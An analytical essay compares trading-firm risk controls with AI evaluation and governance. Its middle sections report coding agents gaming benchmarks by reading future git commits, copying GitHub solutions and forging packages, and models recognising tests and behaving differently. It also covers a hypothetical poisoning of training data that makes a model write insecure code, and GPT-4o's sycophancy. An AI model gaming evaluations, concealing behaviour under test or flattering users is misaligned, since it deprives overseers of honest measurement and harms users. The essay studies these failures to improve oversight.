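Look-ahead bias arises when a backtest uses information that was not yet available on the date it simulates. For example, a strategy might buy shares in companies whose annual profits have risen. Companies publish their results in February or March, but if the researcher's database dates the profit figures 31 December, the simulated strategy trades on them about two months early. A researcher who picks shares for 2015 from today's list of large companies makes a subtler version of the same mistake, because the list leaves out firms that have since collapsed.

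The deflated Sharpe ratio does not help here, because a strategy that uses future data earns large, steady profits in a backtest. It scores well on every statistical test, even if the researcher tried only one strategy, and often the only warning is that the result seems too good. Researchers have to check when each piece of data became available or, better, prevent the program from accessing data from after the simulated trade.

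### The same mistakes in benchmark scores

Suppose an AI developer has trained 20 versions of a model, and each would answer 70% of some large class of questions correctly. The developer tests every version on 500 questions and publishes the best score. The standard error of one score is √(0.7 × 0.3/500), or about 2 percentage points, and the bracketed term in the formula is about 1.9 for *N* = 20. The best score should therefore be about 74%, nearly 4 points too high.

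This assumes the errors are independent. But all the versions usually answer the same questions and struggle with the same ones, so their scores rise and fall together. If the correlation between scores were 0.75, the expected excess would halve to about 2 points. Two points would still matter on a mature benchmark. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, the software-repair test on which Ubiquant's offshoot reported its results, rose by only six points in six months, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

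Developers also choose which version of a model to report on each test. The *IQuest-Coder-V1 Technical Report* gives a score of 81.1% in its main chart for LiveCodeBench, a regularly refreshed set of programming problems. That score comes from a version trained to reason at length, while the chart's other scores come from a version trained to follow instructions, which scored 48.5% on LiveCodeBench. The caption explains this, but IQuestLab's download page for the instruction-following version advertises 81.1% without mentioning that the score is from a different version. The team did not always chart its best model, though, and reported 49.9% on BigCodeBench, another coding test, when a sister model had scored 54.2%. The report also gives the two charted versions identical scores on three tests in a row, which a careful validator would want explained.

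Benchmark contamination, in which test material appears in a model's training data, is a form of look-ahead bias. SWE-bench Verified is especially exposed to it because the solutions are public and developers train their models on public code. Each of its 500 tasks is based on a problem that programmers have already fixed in a public Python project. The model receives a description of the problem and the code from before the fix, and it passes if its repair satisfies tests it is not shown.

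OpenAI looked for contamination by having GPT-5 question three other models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each task over 15 turns. Each of the three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for at least some tasks. Google's model did so for one task when given only the task's identification number. GPT-5 could see the answers while it asked, so OpenAI used another model to check that it had not revealed them. Prathifkumar et al. (2025) cite an earlier experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model named the faulty files 76% of the time from the problem description alone, without seeing the project's structure. These results show that models remember some of the material. They don't show how much this raises the models' scores, but OpenAI stopped reporting the score anyway.

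Trading firms face the same difficulty when they use language models. If a fund backtests a model by asking it to forecast share prices for 2023, and the model's training text runs to 2025, the backtest is worthless however carefully the fund has dated its price data.

AI developers have one advantage over traders, which is that they can pay people to write new test questions. A trading firm that has tuned its strategies to the 2008 crash cannot create another crash to test them on. OpenAI now favours tests that experts write privately. But outsiders cannot check a private test, and the company that owns it may also be using it to promote a product.

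### IQuest-Coder's corrected score

A model can also find a benchmark's answers while the test is running. Programmers usually track a project's changes with a tool called git, which records each change as a commit. If a tester gives a model the old code but leaves the full git history in the folder, the model can look up the later commit that fixed the problem and copy the fix.

This reportedly happened to IQuest-Coder, which was released on 1 January 2026 with a reported score of 81.4% on SWE-bench Verified. *IQuest-Coder-V1* (2026), a technical review published three days later, explains that IQuestLab had used outdated copies of the test environment in which the model could reach future commits. IQuestLab reran the test in the official environment and published a corrected score of 76.2%, a drop of 5.2 points, equivalent to 26 of the 500 tasks.

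The developers' repository, IQuestLab's *IQuest-Coder-V1*, confirms the lower figure. Neither its front page nor the technical report of March 2026 mentions 81.4% or the reason for the change, although the download page links to a clarification about the model's performance. This section therefore relies on the review for the original score and the cause. The repository contains the evaluation code and a complete record of the model's attempts, which is more than many developers publish. Programmers outside the institute appear to have found the problem by reading those records.

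Anyone who backtests for a living would recognise the mistake, since the test contained information from after the date it simulated. According to the technical report, the IQuest team removed overlaps with common benchmarks from its web text and searched its later training data for matching passages. These checks did not cover the environment in which the model was tested.

So a connection with a trading firm did not prevent a clear example of look-ahead bias. This is only one case, and nothing on record indicates that anyone who runs backtests at Ubiquant saw the evaluation before release. The habit of checking for this bias might not carry over because a fund builds its own price database and can date every entry, while users of a coding benchmark get it ready-made and tend to trust it. The incentives also differ, since an inflated score brings an AI developer attention and perhaps some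 later embarrassment, but not trading losses.

Developers with no trading parent have done no better. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain) describes an audit at Cursor, which makes coding tools and a model called Composer. Cursor's copies of the test environment also predated the SWE-bench maintainers' fix. When Cursor deleted the project history and restricted internet access, Composer 2.5's score fell from 74.7% to 54.0% on SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified. The score of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Cursor's own model had the largest drop, which makes the audit more credible than a company's findings about its rivals would be.

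Compared with these figures, IQuestLab's error looks ordinary and its correction prompt. Testers with a strict procedure are better protected from such errors, whatever their background. Epoch AI, a research group, deletes all history after the date of each problem and allows no network access, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page. It did not need a hedge fund to teach it this procedure, though a careful trading firm would handle price data the same way.

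Leaks have also persisted despite repeated warnings. SWE-bench Pro had the same flaw as its predecessor, and *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) reports that removing future commits cut the score of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from 57.45% to 50.58%. Jain found a gap of less than one point for the same model and benchmark, even with internet access also restricted. The size of the effect evidently depends on how testers set up and instruct the model. When researchers told two of Alibaba's Qwen models to inspect the project history, access to future commits raised the models' scores by 17 and 21 points.

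A leak can change a ranking as well as a score. *Ouroboros* (2026) compares two systems for running coding agents on SWE-bench Pro. Its developers had to reverse their interpretation of the gap between them after excluding every task on which either system had accessed the reference solution.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, October 2026) describes repairs to the benchmark. One leading model had copied solutions word for word from the code-sharing site GitHub on 351 tasks it appeared to have solved, and only 237 of those results held up once the team blocked the site. Some agents that could not download a fix forged a version of the software package they needed. The team now lets an agent connect only to the model that runs it, and grades the agent's work in a clean copy of the environment.

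Look-ahead bias enters a backtest only through a researcher's mistake, but a coding agent may search for the answer itself, and more capable agents seem to be better at finding it. In Jain's audit, the gap on SWE-bench Pro grew from under 1 point for Opus 4.6 to 14 points for Opus 4.8, although OpenAI's models showed no such increase. A test environment that kept last year's model from finding the answers may therefore fail to stop this year's.

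### When a reassuring score is the dangerous one

A backtest estimates average profit, and the costly mistake is to overestimate it. In a test for dangerous capabilities, a score that is too high leads the developer to add unnecessary safeguards, but one that is too low can lead it to release a dangerous model. Leaked answers usually raise the score, so a test that marks correct work as wrong is more worrying here.

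Such tests are common. OpenAI had engineers examine 138 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model did not solve consistently, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. These were the tasks most likely to be faulty, so the percentage does not apply to the whole benchmark, but it still amounts to about 82 of the 500 tasks. In one task, the tests require a function name that the problem description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after estimating that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken too.

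OpenAI uses coding scores partly to judge how close its models are to dangerous capabilities, and it acknowledges that flawed tests can distort the case for a model's safety. The same flaw in a test of hacking skill would make a model look weaker than it is. Trading firms have less reason to look for errors that understate performance, because a firm that wrongly rejects a profitable strategy loses only the profit it would have made.

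Picking the best of many versions can also make a model look safer than it is when the test counts harmful answers. Suppose 20 versions of a model each give a harmful answer to 1% of dangerous requests, and the developer tries 500 requests on each. A typical version will give about five harmful answers. But if the results are independent, there is a 56% chance that at least one version will give one harmful answer or none. A developer that released this version and quoted its score would report a rate of 0.2% or less, when the true rate is 1%. The developer can avoid this error as a careful trader would, by testing the chosen version again on requests that played no part in the choice.

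Averages can mislead too. An investor can reasonably average good and bad days because profits make up for losses, but refusing nine dangerous requests does not make up for answering the tenth. In the *IQuest-Coder-V1 Technical Report*, the main instruction-following model has an overall safety score of 67.8%, averaged over seven test sets, including one that also gives credit for answering harmless questions. The model refused only 57.3% of the requests in HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. The report gives no safety scores for the two versions in its headline chart.

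### Models that recognise a test

Backtesting a trading strategy does not change the past prices it is tested on. The market may react once the firm starts trading, but that reaction cannot affect the backtest. A language model reads the test itself, so it may recognize that it is being tested and could behave better than it would afterwards.

Some of the 2026 evidence comes from coding benchmarks. OpenAI published part of GPT-5.2's reasoning on a SWE-bench Verified task whose description left out a parameter that the tests required. The model recalled the parameter from a later release of the software, then reasoned, "Hidden tests will check new behavior," a thought that an ordinary repair job would not call for. Jain describes an agent that tried to reproduce a bug reported in 2019 and could not, because the tester had built the environment after the bug was fixed. The agent inferred that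 a solution already existed and began searching for it instead of working one out.

In both cases, recognising the situation helped the model towards a higher score. Neither case shows a model hiding a dangerous ability or pretending to be harmless, but the same skill would let a model do either, which was Schuett's concern about evaluations that look only at behaviour. Jain also warns that models may behave differently when tested, in ways that blocking access to the answers will not prevent.

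Test recognition would be harder to correct for than luck. Suppose a model recognises a fraction *r* of its tests and behaves perfectly in those, but otherwise gives a harmful answer with probability *p*. The tester will measure a rate of (1 − *r*)*p*. If *r* is 90% and *p* is 1%, the measured rate is 0.1%, a tenth of what the public would experience. Running more tests of the same kind would make the estimate more precise without removing the bias. The deflated Sharpe ratio can correct for luck because a researcher can count the trials, but nobody can reliably count the tests a model has recognised, since it might recognise a test without saying so in its written reasoning.

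After a backtest, trading firms run small live trials, which are a better guide than the backtest because only live results can't be tuned in advance. An AI developer can similarly release a model to a few customers and watch how it handles their requests, which are real and so contain none of the artificial clues found in tests. But a small trial may miss rare harmful answers, and a developer of open-weight models has to run the trial on its own computers before it publishes the parameters.

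## Unauthorised changes to a live model

A validator approves one version of a model, and that approval is worth little if somebody can alter the model the next day. Firms guard against this with change control, the rules on who may alter a live system, who must approve the change and what record they must keep.

### How change control works

Suppose a researcher at a trading firm wants to raise one of a model's parameters from 0.2 to 0.3 so that the model reacts faster to recent prices. The researcher writes down the change, the reason for it and its expected effect on trading. Someone who had no part in the work reads the proposal and can refuse it. The firm then runs the old and new versions on the same data, away from the live market, and checks that their orders differ in the way the researcher predicted.

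Once a change is approved, a release program installs the new version and logs who proposed it, who approved it and when it went live. Researchers cannot write to the live system themselves. Without that restriction, nothing would enforce the review, and people in a hurry would skip it.

After the release, a monitoring program keeps checking that the live model is the approved one. It can use a hash, a short code computed from a file, which in practice changes if anything in the file does. The program recomputes the hash of the live parameters every few minutes and alerts staff if it differs from the one on record. They can then roll back to the last approved version and find out what happened. The alert does not depend on anyone judging whether the change was good, so it catches typing errors as well as fraud. But it fails if someone can alter both the parameters and the recorded hash.

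### Two Sigma's open database

Some staff at the hedge fund Two Sigma warned that many employees had unrestricted access to a database of parameters for some of the firm's trading models, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Ex-Two Sigma Quant Charged With Fraud by Federal Prosecutors* (2025). Anyone with that access could change how an approved model behaved without new approval.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, settled charges against Two Sigma in January 2025. The SEC (2025) found that employees had identified weaknesses in the firm's models by March 2019 and recognised that these weaknesses could hurt clients' returns. Two Sigma adopted no written policies to deal with them and did not act until August 2023. In the meantime, one employee made unauthorised changes to more than a dozen models.

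The SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025), a notice of a later lawsuit, names the employee as Jian Wu and dates the changes from November 2021 to August 2023. Wu allegedly told the firm that his models produced unique forecasts, although his changes had made at least fourteen of them largely copy the forecasts of other Two Sigma models.

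Copying matters because a fund combines many models partly so that their errors cancel out. Suppose a fund trades on two models whose daily results each have a standard deviation of $1 million. If the results are independent, the combined standard deviation is about $1.4 million. If one model copies the other, it is $2 million, because the managers have unknowingly put twice the money on one model. The SEC alleges that Wu's changes led Two Sigma to trade in amounts and concentrations it had not intended.

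Some clients lost at least $165 million, which Two Sigma repaid during the investigation. West Side Spirit's *UES Finance Executive, Now a Fugitive, Indicted for Massive Hedge Fund Fraud* (2025) reports unintended gains of $450 million for others, some of them in funds in which the firm's own employees invest. Two Sigma paid $90 million in penalties, without admitting or denying the findings, in a settlement that also covered its employee separation agreements.

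It is unclear why the firm took so long. In a March 2023 regulatory filing, it disclosed that a dispute between its two founders was affecting employees' ability to carry out important research and engineering projects. Wu has blamed the feud for the weak controls, but he has an obvious interest in doing so, and staff had found the weakness four years before that filing. The firm may also have delayed because restricting access would have slowed researchers down immediately, while leaving the database open caused no known loss for more than two and a half years.

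Two Sigma had the technical skill to fix the problem, a legal duty to its clients and their money at stake, yet it left a known flaw open for more than four years. "Doing nothing for years is not the answer," said Sanjay Wadhwa, then the SEC's acting head of enforcement. Other trading firms may have quietly closed similar gaps, but this case counts against the idea that people from trading will bring good change control to an AI company. The firm also kept making money despite poor governance. One of its funds gained 16% in the first nine months of 2026, and its founders were still in dispute that October, according to Hedgeweek's *Two Sigma executive to exit amid ongoing founders' dispute*.

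### The criminal case

On 11 September 2025, the day the SEC sued Wu, federal prosecutors in Manhattan announced charges of wire fraud, securities fraud and money laundering against him. Each charge carries a maximum sentence of 20 years. In the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud*, prosecutors allege that Wu waited until the firm had approved and released his models, then secretly changed their parameters. They also allege that he tested models on data that misrepresented how they would perform after release, and that he made further changes to hide the earlier ones after the firm had caught him.

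Prosecutors say his motive was pay. Two Sigma awarded him about $23 million for 2022, compared with the $2.8 million he said it paid him in 2021.

No court has ruled on these allegations. In a December 2023 petition, Wu denied responsibility for the losses and blamed them on "abysmally weak controls and reckless investments decisions". He also said that researchers commonly changed their own models without approval. If this is true, it helps his defence and makes the firm look worse, because a dishonest change is hard to spot when many honest ones also bypass review. Prosecutors described Wu as a fugitive when they announced the charges, and news outlets have not reported an arrest since.

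It is also uncertain how Two Sigma discovered the changes. West Side Spirit traces Wu's downfall to an anonymous post on the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu in January 2023, which included a chart of the author's pay rising to $23.5 million. The post spread widely, and people in the industry guessed that the author worked at Two Sigma. The firm suspended Wu seven months later, so the evidence for a connection is weak. If the newspaper is right, a boast about pay led to the discovery of changes that an automatic comparison with the approved parameters could have caught on the first day.

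### Edits to Grok's instructions

In February 2025, users of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, noticed a new line in its system prompt, the instructions a developer gives a chatbot before any conversation begins. The line instructed Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, quoted xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin as saying that an employee had made the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". Babuschkin said the employee had come from OpenAI and had not fully absorbed xAI's culture. But eWeek reported that he also said code reviewers had missed the edit, so the employee's unfamiliarity with xAI's culture explains only part of the failure.

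The next edit did more damage. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, somebody changed the prompt for the version of Grok that replies to posts on X, Musk's social network. Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory, in answer to unrelated questions. One user had asked about a picture of a dog (The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses*, 2025). Aric Toler, a New York Times reporter, documented the behaviour the same day. The behaviour lasted several hours (heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt*).

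xAI said the edit was unauthorised and that whoever made it had bypassed the review process for prompts. It restored the old prompt and promised to publish Grok's prompts, add checks so that no employee could change them without review, and have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* noted that xAI did not identify the person or explain how the edit had got through.

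Edits to a prompt can also change a model's answers on subjects the editor did not have in mind. On 15 May, Grok cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews murdered in the Holocaust. The Decoder suggested that the edited prompt might have caused this too, because it reportedly told Grok to be sceptical of mainstream narratives. The evidence for that wording is Grok's own account of its instructions, and chatbots sometimes invent such accounts.

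Two months later, Grok called itself "MechaHitler" after an update brought back a set of discarded instructions. The update was live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). xAI did not blame an unauthorised edit this time, so a rule about who may approve changes would not have been enough. Running the old and new versions side by side might have exposed the fault. The same test might have exposed the fault in the trading firm Knight Capital's 2012 release, which also revived old code, before it went out. The round-the-clock monitoring that xAI had promised in May evidently did not end the problem quickly in July.

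The alleged tampering at Two Sigma went on for 21 months, whereas the May edit to Grok lasted hours. The difference is due to outside scrutiny, not better controls at xAI. Outsiders caught both of Grok's unauthorised edits because anyone could read its answers and, in February, its instructions as well, but nobody outside a hedge fund can see its models' parameters. Babuschkin said of the February edit that "the system is working as it should", since users had found the line and xAI had removed it at once. He had a point about openness, but users can report a bad answer only after Grok has given it.

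Both companies reversed the changes, but only Two Sigma compensated anyone. It could estimate each client's losses from its trading records. No such records exist for people who read false claims about a genocide, and xAI owed them no duty comparable to Two Sigma's duty to its clients. Two Sigma's penalty was $90 million, while the known consequences of the two prompt edits for xAI were embarrassment and some extra work.

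### What developers say about their own staff

An employee can change how a chatbot behaves by editing its system prompt, altering its training data or replacing its weights, the parameters learned in training. Of these, AI developers say most about protecting the weights, mainly from theft. OpenAI said in 2024 that staff needed more than one person's approval to access the storage holding its sensitive research models. In May 2025 Anthropic announced more than 100 security controls, including two-person authorisation for access to weights and stricter management of changes. But Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats its security standard had to withstand at the time.

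A rule that stops one employee from copying the weights should also make it harder for that employee to replace them. Its effectiveness depends partly on how many people can approve a request and how often they refuse one, and neither company gave these details. Two-person approval also depends on the second person paying attention, and xAI's reviewers missed a single sentence of plain English.

System prompts are the easiest of the three to disclose. Anthropic publishes the prompts for its Claude apps, and xAI has put Grok's on GitHub. Readers can compare published versions, but they have to trust that the company is running the prompt it published. Developers generally disclose less about who can add or alter training data, where a patient insider might do the most lasting harm.

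### Changes that leave no trace in the accounts

A changed trading parameter eventually affects the firm's daily profits, which people watch closely. The firm can also run the approved version on yesterday's prices and compare its orders with those the live model sent. The changes at Two Sigma affected profits by hundreds of millions of dollars, but the firm didn't act until 2023. Some of the effects were gains, which people seldom investigate as thoroughly as losses.

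A language model's disposition, its tendency to act in a certain way in certain circumstances, may change without affecting any number. Suppose an employee adds training examples that teach a model to write insecure code whenever a request mentions a particular company, and suppose one request in a million mentions it. A test on 10,000 ordinary requests would miss the fault 99% of the time. If the public sent 100 million requests a day, the model would write insecure code about 100 times a day for users dealing with that company. Those users would probably blame their own programmers, and the developer's revenue would stay the same.

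The May edit to Grok was easy to spot because it affected answers to questions unrelated to South Africa. If it had affected only questions about South Africa, users might have taken much longer to notice, and some would have mistaken those answers for the model's ordinary errors.

Comparing hashes would not help with the insecure code either. The tampering happened before anyone approved the model, so the approved version already contains the fault. Reviewers cannot find it by reading the weights. They would have to check the training data, keep a record of who added each batch and have a second person approve it. Even then, if a batch of a million examples contains 250 bad ones, a reviewer who reads a random thousand has a 78% chance of seeing none of them.

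Outsiders find it even harder to tell what has changed. Tests in April 2025 found that Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of misinformation, although xAI said that the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspected that the company had adjusted the model in another way. An ordinary update or different search results could also explain the change, and nobody outside xAI could tell which explanation was right. Babuschkin replied "Good point" when someone asked for more openness about such controls.

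Users of an open-weight model can check by hash that nobody has altered their copy since its release. But if an insider at a developer such as DeepSeek tampered with a model before release, every copy would contain the change, and the developer could not recall the copies.

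## Limits and kill switches

Trading firms expect that a faulty program will sometimes get past every reviewer, so they also limit the damage it can do before somebody stops it. Pre-trade limits block individual orders, and a kill switch stops a whole system at once, by hand or automatically.

### One order's path to the exchange

Suppose a trading program generates an order to buy 500 shares at $50 each, worth $25,000 in total. Before the order leaves the firm, a separate program checks it against limits that staff set in advance. It might reject any order above $250,000 or with a price more than 3% away from the latest market price, which would catch an order for 500,000 shares or one at $500 a share. The checking program also counts recent orders, because a trading program stuck in a loop can send thousands of small orders that each pass the other checks.

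The next check caps exposure, the amount the firm has at stake. If the firm limits itself to $10 million of this company's shares, already holds $9.9 million and is waiting for the exchange to fill orders for another $90,000, the new order would bring the total to $10.015 million, so the checking program rejects it. If the program counted only the shares the firm already owned, it would let the order through.

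Once the exchange fills an order, the firm tracks the strategy's profit or loss continuously. If the strategy loses more than a set amount in a day, say $200,000, the system cancels its waiting orders and refuses new ones until an authorised person turns the strategy back on. Staff can also trigger a kill switch manually if they see a problem that no limit covers. Neither kind of halt undoes trades already made, so the firm still has to sell whatever it bought.

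Exchanges have their own controls. For most of the trading day in the United States, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 share index triggers a circuit breaker, which halts trading in all shares for 15 minutes. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires exchanges to be able to cancel a member's waiting orders, for example when the member's systems have failed and it asks for help.

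All of these controls work even when no one knows what went wrong. This matters because finding a fault can take hours, and a trading program can do a lot of damage in that time.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a broker and trading firm that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in American shares. On 1 August 2012 it lost more than $460 million because of a faulty software release. The fullest account is the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

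In late July, Knight installed new code on seven of the eight servers of its order router, a program that splits large orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. A technician missed the eighth server. Knight had no written procedure requiring a colleague to check the work, and nobody noticed. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted, and it reused the on/off setting that had once activated Power Peg. Any order with that setting switched on would therefore start the old code on the eighth server.

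Power Peg originally stopped sending orders once it had traded enough shares. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that tracked those shares, which disabled the automatic stop, and did not retest Power Peg afterward.

At 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system at Knight began emailing staff about an error labelled "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these emails. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

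After the market opened, 212 customer orders reached the eighth server and set off about 4 million trades. Senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could block an order. The monitoring screen did not display the limits or raise alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. While the router kept trading, technicians searched for the fault and removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, which started Power Peg on those servers too.

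Knight took about 45 minutes to stop the orders. By then it had bought $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies and sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 others. It lost an average of roughly $10 million a minute on these positions. At that rate, a halt after two minutes would have limited the loss to about $20 million. The loss might have been even smaller, since at that point the technicians had not yet made the fault worse and a small position is easier to sell than a large one.

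A working exposure cap would have triggered faster than any person could have reacted. Knight built up $6.65 billion of positions in 45 minutes, or about $150 million a minute. At that average pace, the account would have passed its $2 million limit in under a second.

Knight already knew how to build such a control, since one of its trading groups had strategies that shut down automatically when they exceeded their loss limits. The firm may have seen less need for a shutdown on the router because the router was only supposed to carry out decisions made elsewhere. Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when a trading desk left test data in a live system and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that particular problem without asking what else could send mistaken orders.

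Some other investors bought or sold at distorted prices, because prices in 37 stocks moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) announced as its first case under a rule on market access. Cases like this become public because the limits failed, whereas a firm has no reason to disclose the small loss it takes when a limit works.

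### Rules in the United States, Europe and China

The SEC adopted that rule in November 2010, and Knight had been subject to it for about a year when its router failed. The rule, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), requires a broker with access to an exchange to have controls designed to reject orders that would exceed preset credit or capital thresholds, that have an unreasonable price or size, or that look like duplicates. The broker must keep the financial controls under its direct and exclusive control, so a hedge fund that trades through a broker cannot switch them off. The broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply.

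Knight's compliance staff had concluded that the firm met the rule but had never considered what would happen if the router itself malfunctioned. The chief executive then signed a certificate stating that Knight had "processes" to comply, which is not what the rule requires. FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, reports in *Market Access Rule* that some brokers have since set unreasonable limits. Some also lack adequate procedures for changing limits during the day, such as requiring approval or making sure that a temporary increase expires.

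The American rule does not mention a kill switch, although the SEC faulted Knight for having no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. By contrast, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called RTS 6, explicitly requires firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel any or all of their unfilled orders immediately. ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017), guidance from the EU's securities regulator, calls this ability essential to risk management and orderly markets.

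RTS 6 also requires a firm to know which algorithm and which trader or client is responsible for each order, so that it can stop the right one. A strategy must switch off after a set number of repeated executions and stay off until a designated person turns it back on. Both the trader and someone who does not report to the trader must monitor trading, and alerts must arrive within five seconds of the event. The firm must be able to shut a system down without disrupting the market, and it must test its arrangements for doing so every year. It may let a blocked order through only for a specific trade in exceptional circumstances, after its risk staff have checked the order and a designated person has authorised it.

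China's securities regulator issued its first comprehensive rules on program trading in May 2024, and they took effect that October. By then such trading made up more than a quarter of the volume in mainland shares, according to the lawyer Yin Ge. The rules apply directly to private fund managers, so they bind High-Flyer. In the translation published by Conventus Law, a fund must immediately suspend trading, cancel its orders or take similar steps if a technical failure or serious human error could disrupt the market. Its systems need working thresholds, monitoring for abnormal activity and an emergency response. Before trading, the fund must also report its strategy type, maximum order rate and software, and receive confirmation.

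The Shanghai Stock Exchange's *上海证券交易所程序化交易管理实施细则*, rules in force since July 2025, add that people must be able to cancel orders quickly, suspend new ones and isolate the system. Accounts that send or cancel at least 300 orders a second, or 20,000 a day, count as high-frequency, and most of these must also file a plan for system failures. Liang Wenfeng's fund therefore has a legal duty to keep a way of stopping its trading programs. This duty covers trading on the exchange and does not extend to the models DeepSeek releases.

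### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 Anthropic had to switch off its two most powerful models within hours of receiving a government order. It had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, was available only to selected customers. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received the order to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. It had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Both models were down by shortly after midnight, according to Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026). Older Claude models stayed available.

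The government acted over a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, researchers at Amazon had used Fable 5 to get information about carrying out a cyberattack, and this was the first government intervention to suspend general access to a model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique amounted to asking the model to fix flaws in a particular body of code, and that it had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Anthropic argued that no developer can yet prevent every jailbreak, and that withdrawing models over narrow ones would stop nearly all new releases if the same standard applied to every developer.

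This is a serious objection to the trigger, since a limit that every product exceeds gives no useful signal. But a company is badly placed to decide alone whether a flaw in its product is minor. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that before the White House issued the order, it asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to patch or withdraw Fable 5, and he declined (SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026)). Sacks is a longstanding critic of Anthropic, so his account calls for some caution. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had much to lose from a withdrawal. European regulators require independent monitoring at trading firms because traders have the same kind of conflict of interest.

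Anthropic's switch was fast but crude. The order covered one group of users, but the company could comply only by disconnecting everyone. The British MP Tom Tugendhat complained that dozens of hospitals and companies in Britain had lost access overnight. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that the cut-off could interrupt customers' own software, especially software that automatically adopted the latest model. A trading firm that halts a strategy bears most of the harm itself, but much of the harm from halting an AI model falls on customers, who will press for its return. A tested plan for moving them to an older model would make the switch easier to use.

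The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned on 1 July. Anthropic had added safeguards that sent some cybersecurity requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Some users complained that the safeguards also caught ordinary coding and basic biology requests. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a fragile truce. DW reported that the government had meanwhile asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first. That restriction is closer to a pre-trade limit than to a kill switch.

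The government acted like an exchange suspending a member. But an exchange publishes its conditions for suspension in advance, and Anthropic said the letter it received gave no details of the security concern. The company supports giving government the power to block unsafe releases through a transparent legal process. It complied with this order but objected that there had been no such process.

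### Rolling back GPT-4o

OpenAI's withdrawal of an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, was slower and began with user complaints. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, agreed with their doubts, and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. When one user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations, ChatGPT's replies included "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger" (*The User Is Always… a Genius!*).

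OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the timeline of the release and rollback. The company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April 2025, finished on Friday and watched users' reactions over the weekend. By Sunday it had recognised that something was wrong. Late that night, staff changed the system prompt to reduce the worst of the behaviour, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days, two of them after OpenAI had recognised the problem.

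Some of that delay was sensible. OpenAI said it took a day over the rollback to keep the service stable and avoid causing new faults, and Knight's technicians had made things worse with a hurried rollback. The quick change to the prompt reduced the harm in the meantime. More of the delay came from OpenAI's earlier decision to release the update. Some of its expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy at that stage, its other measurements looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version.

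The results of that trial were misleading because of how OpenAI had trained the model. The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals used in training, and people sometimes give higher ratings to answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the signal that had limited flattery. An automatic halt tied to user ratings would probably not have stopped the update, because the fault raised those ratings. OpenAI has since said that it will block a launch over behaviour problems even when the numbers look good.

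### Training runs and models used inside the company

Anthropic and OpenAI each stopped a service, which means refusing or redirecting outside requests. A training run is in some ways easier to stop, because no customers depend on it and the software regularly saves the unfinished model. The developer can usually resume later, having lost little except time on expensive chips.

Deciding when to stop is harder. Amazon's researchers found the problem in Fable 5, and users complained about GPT-4o, but no outsider can report a fault in a model that exists only on its developer's computers. The developer has to test the unfinished model and act on the results while its staff hope to finish it.

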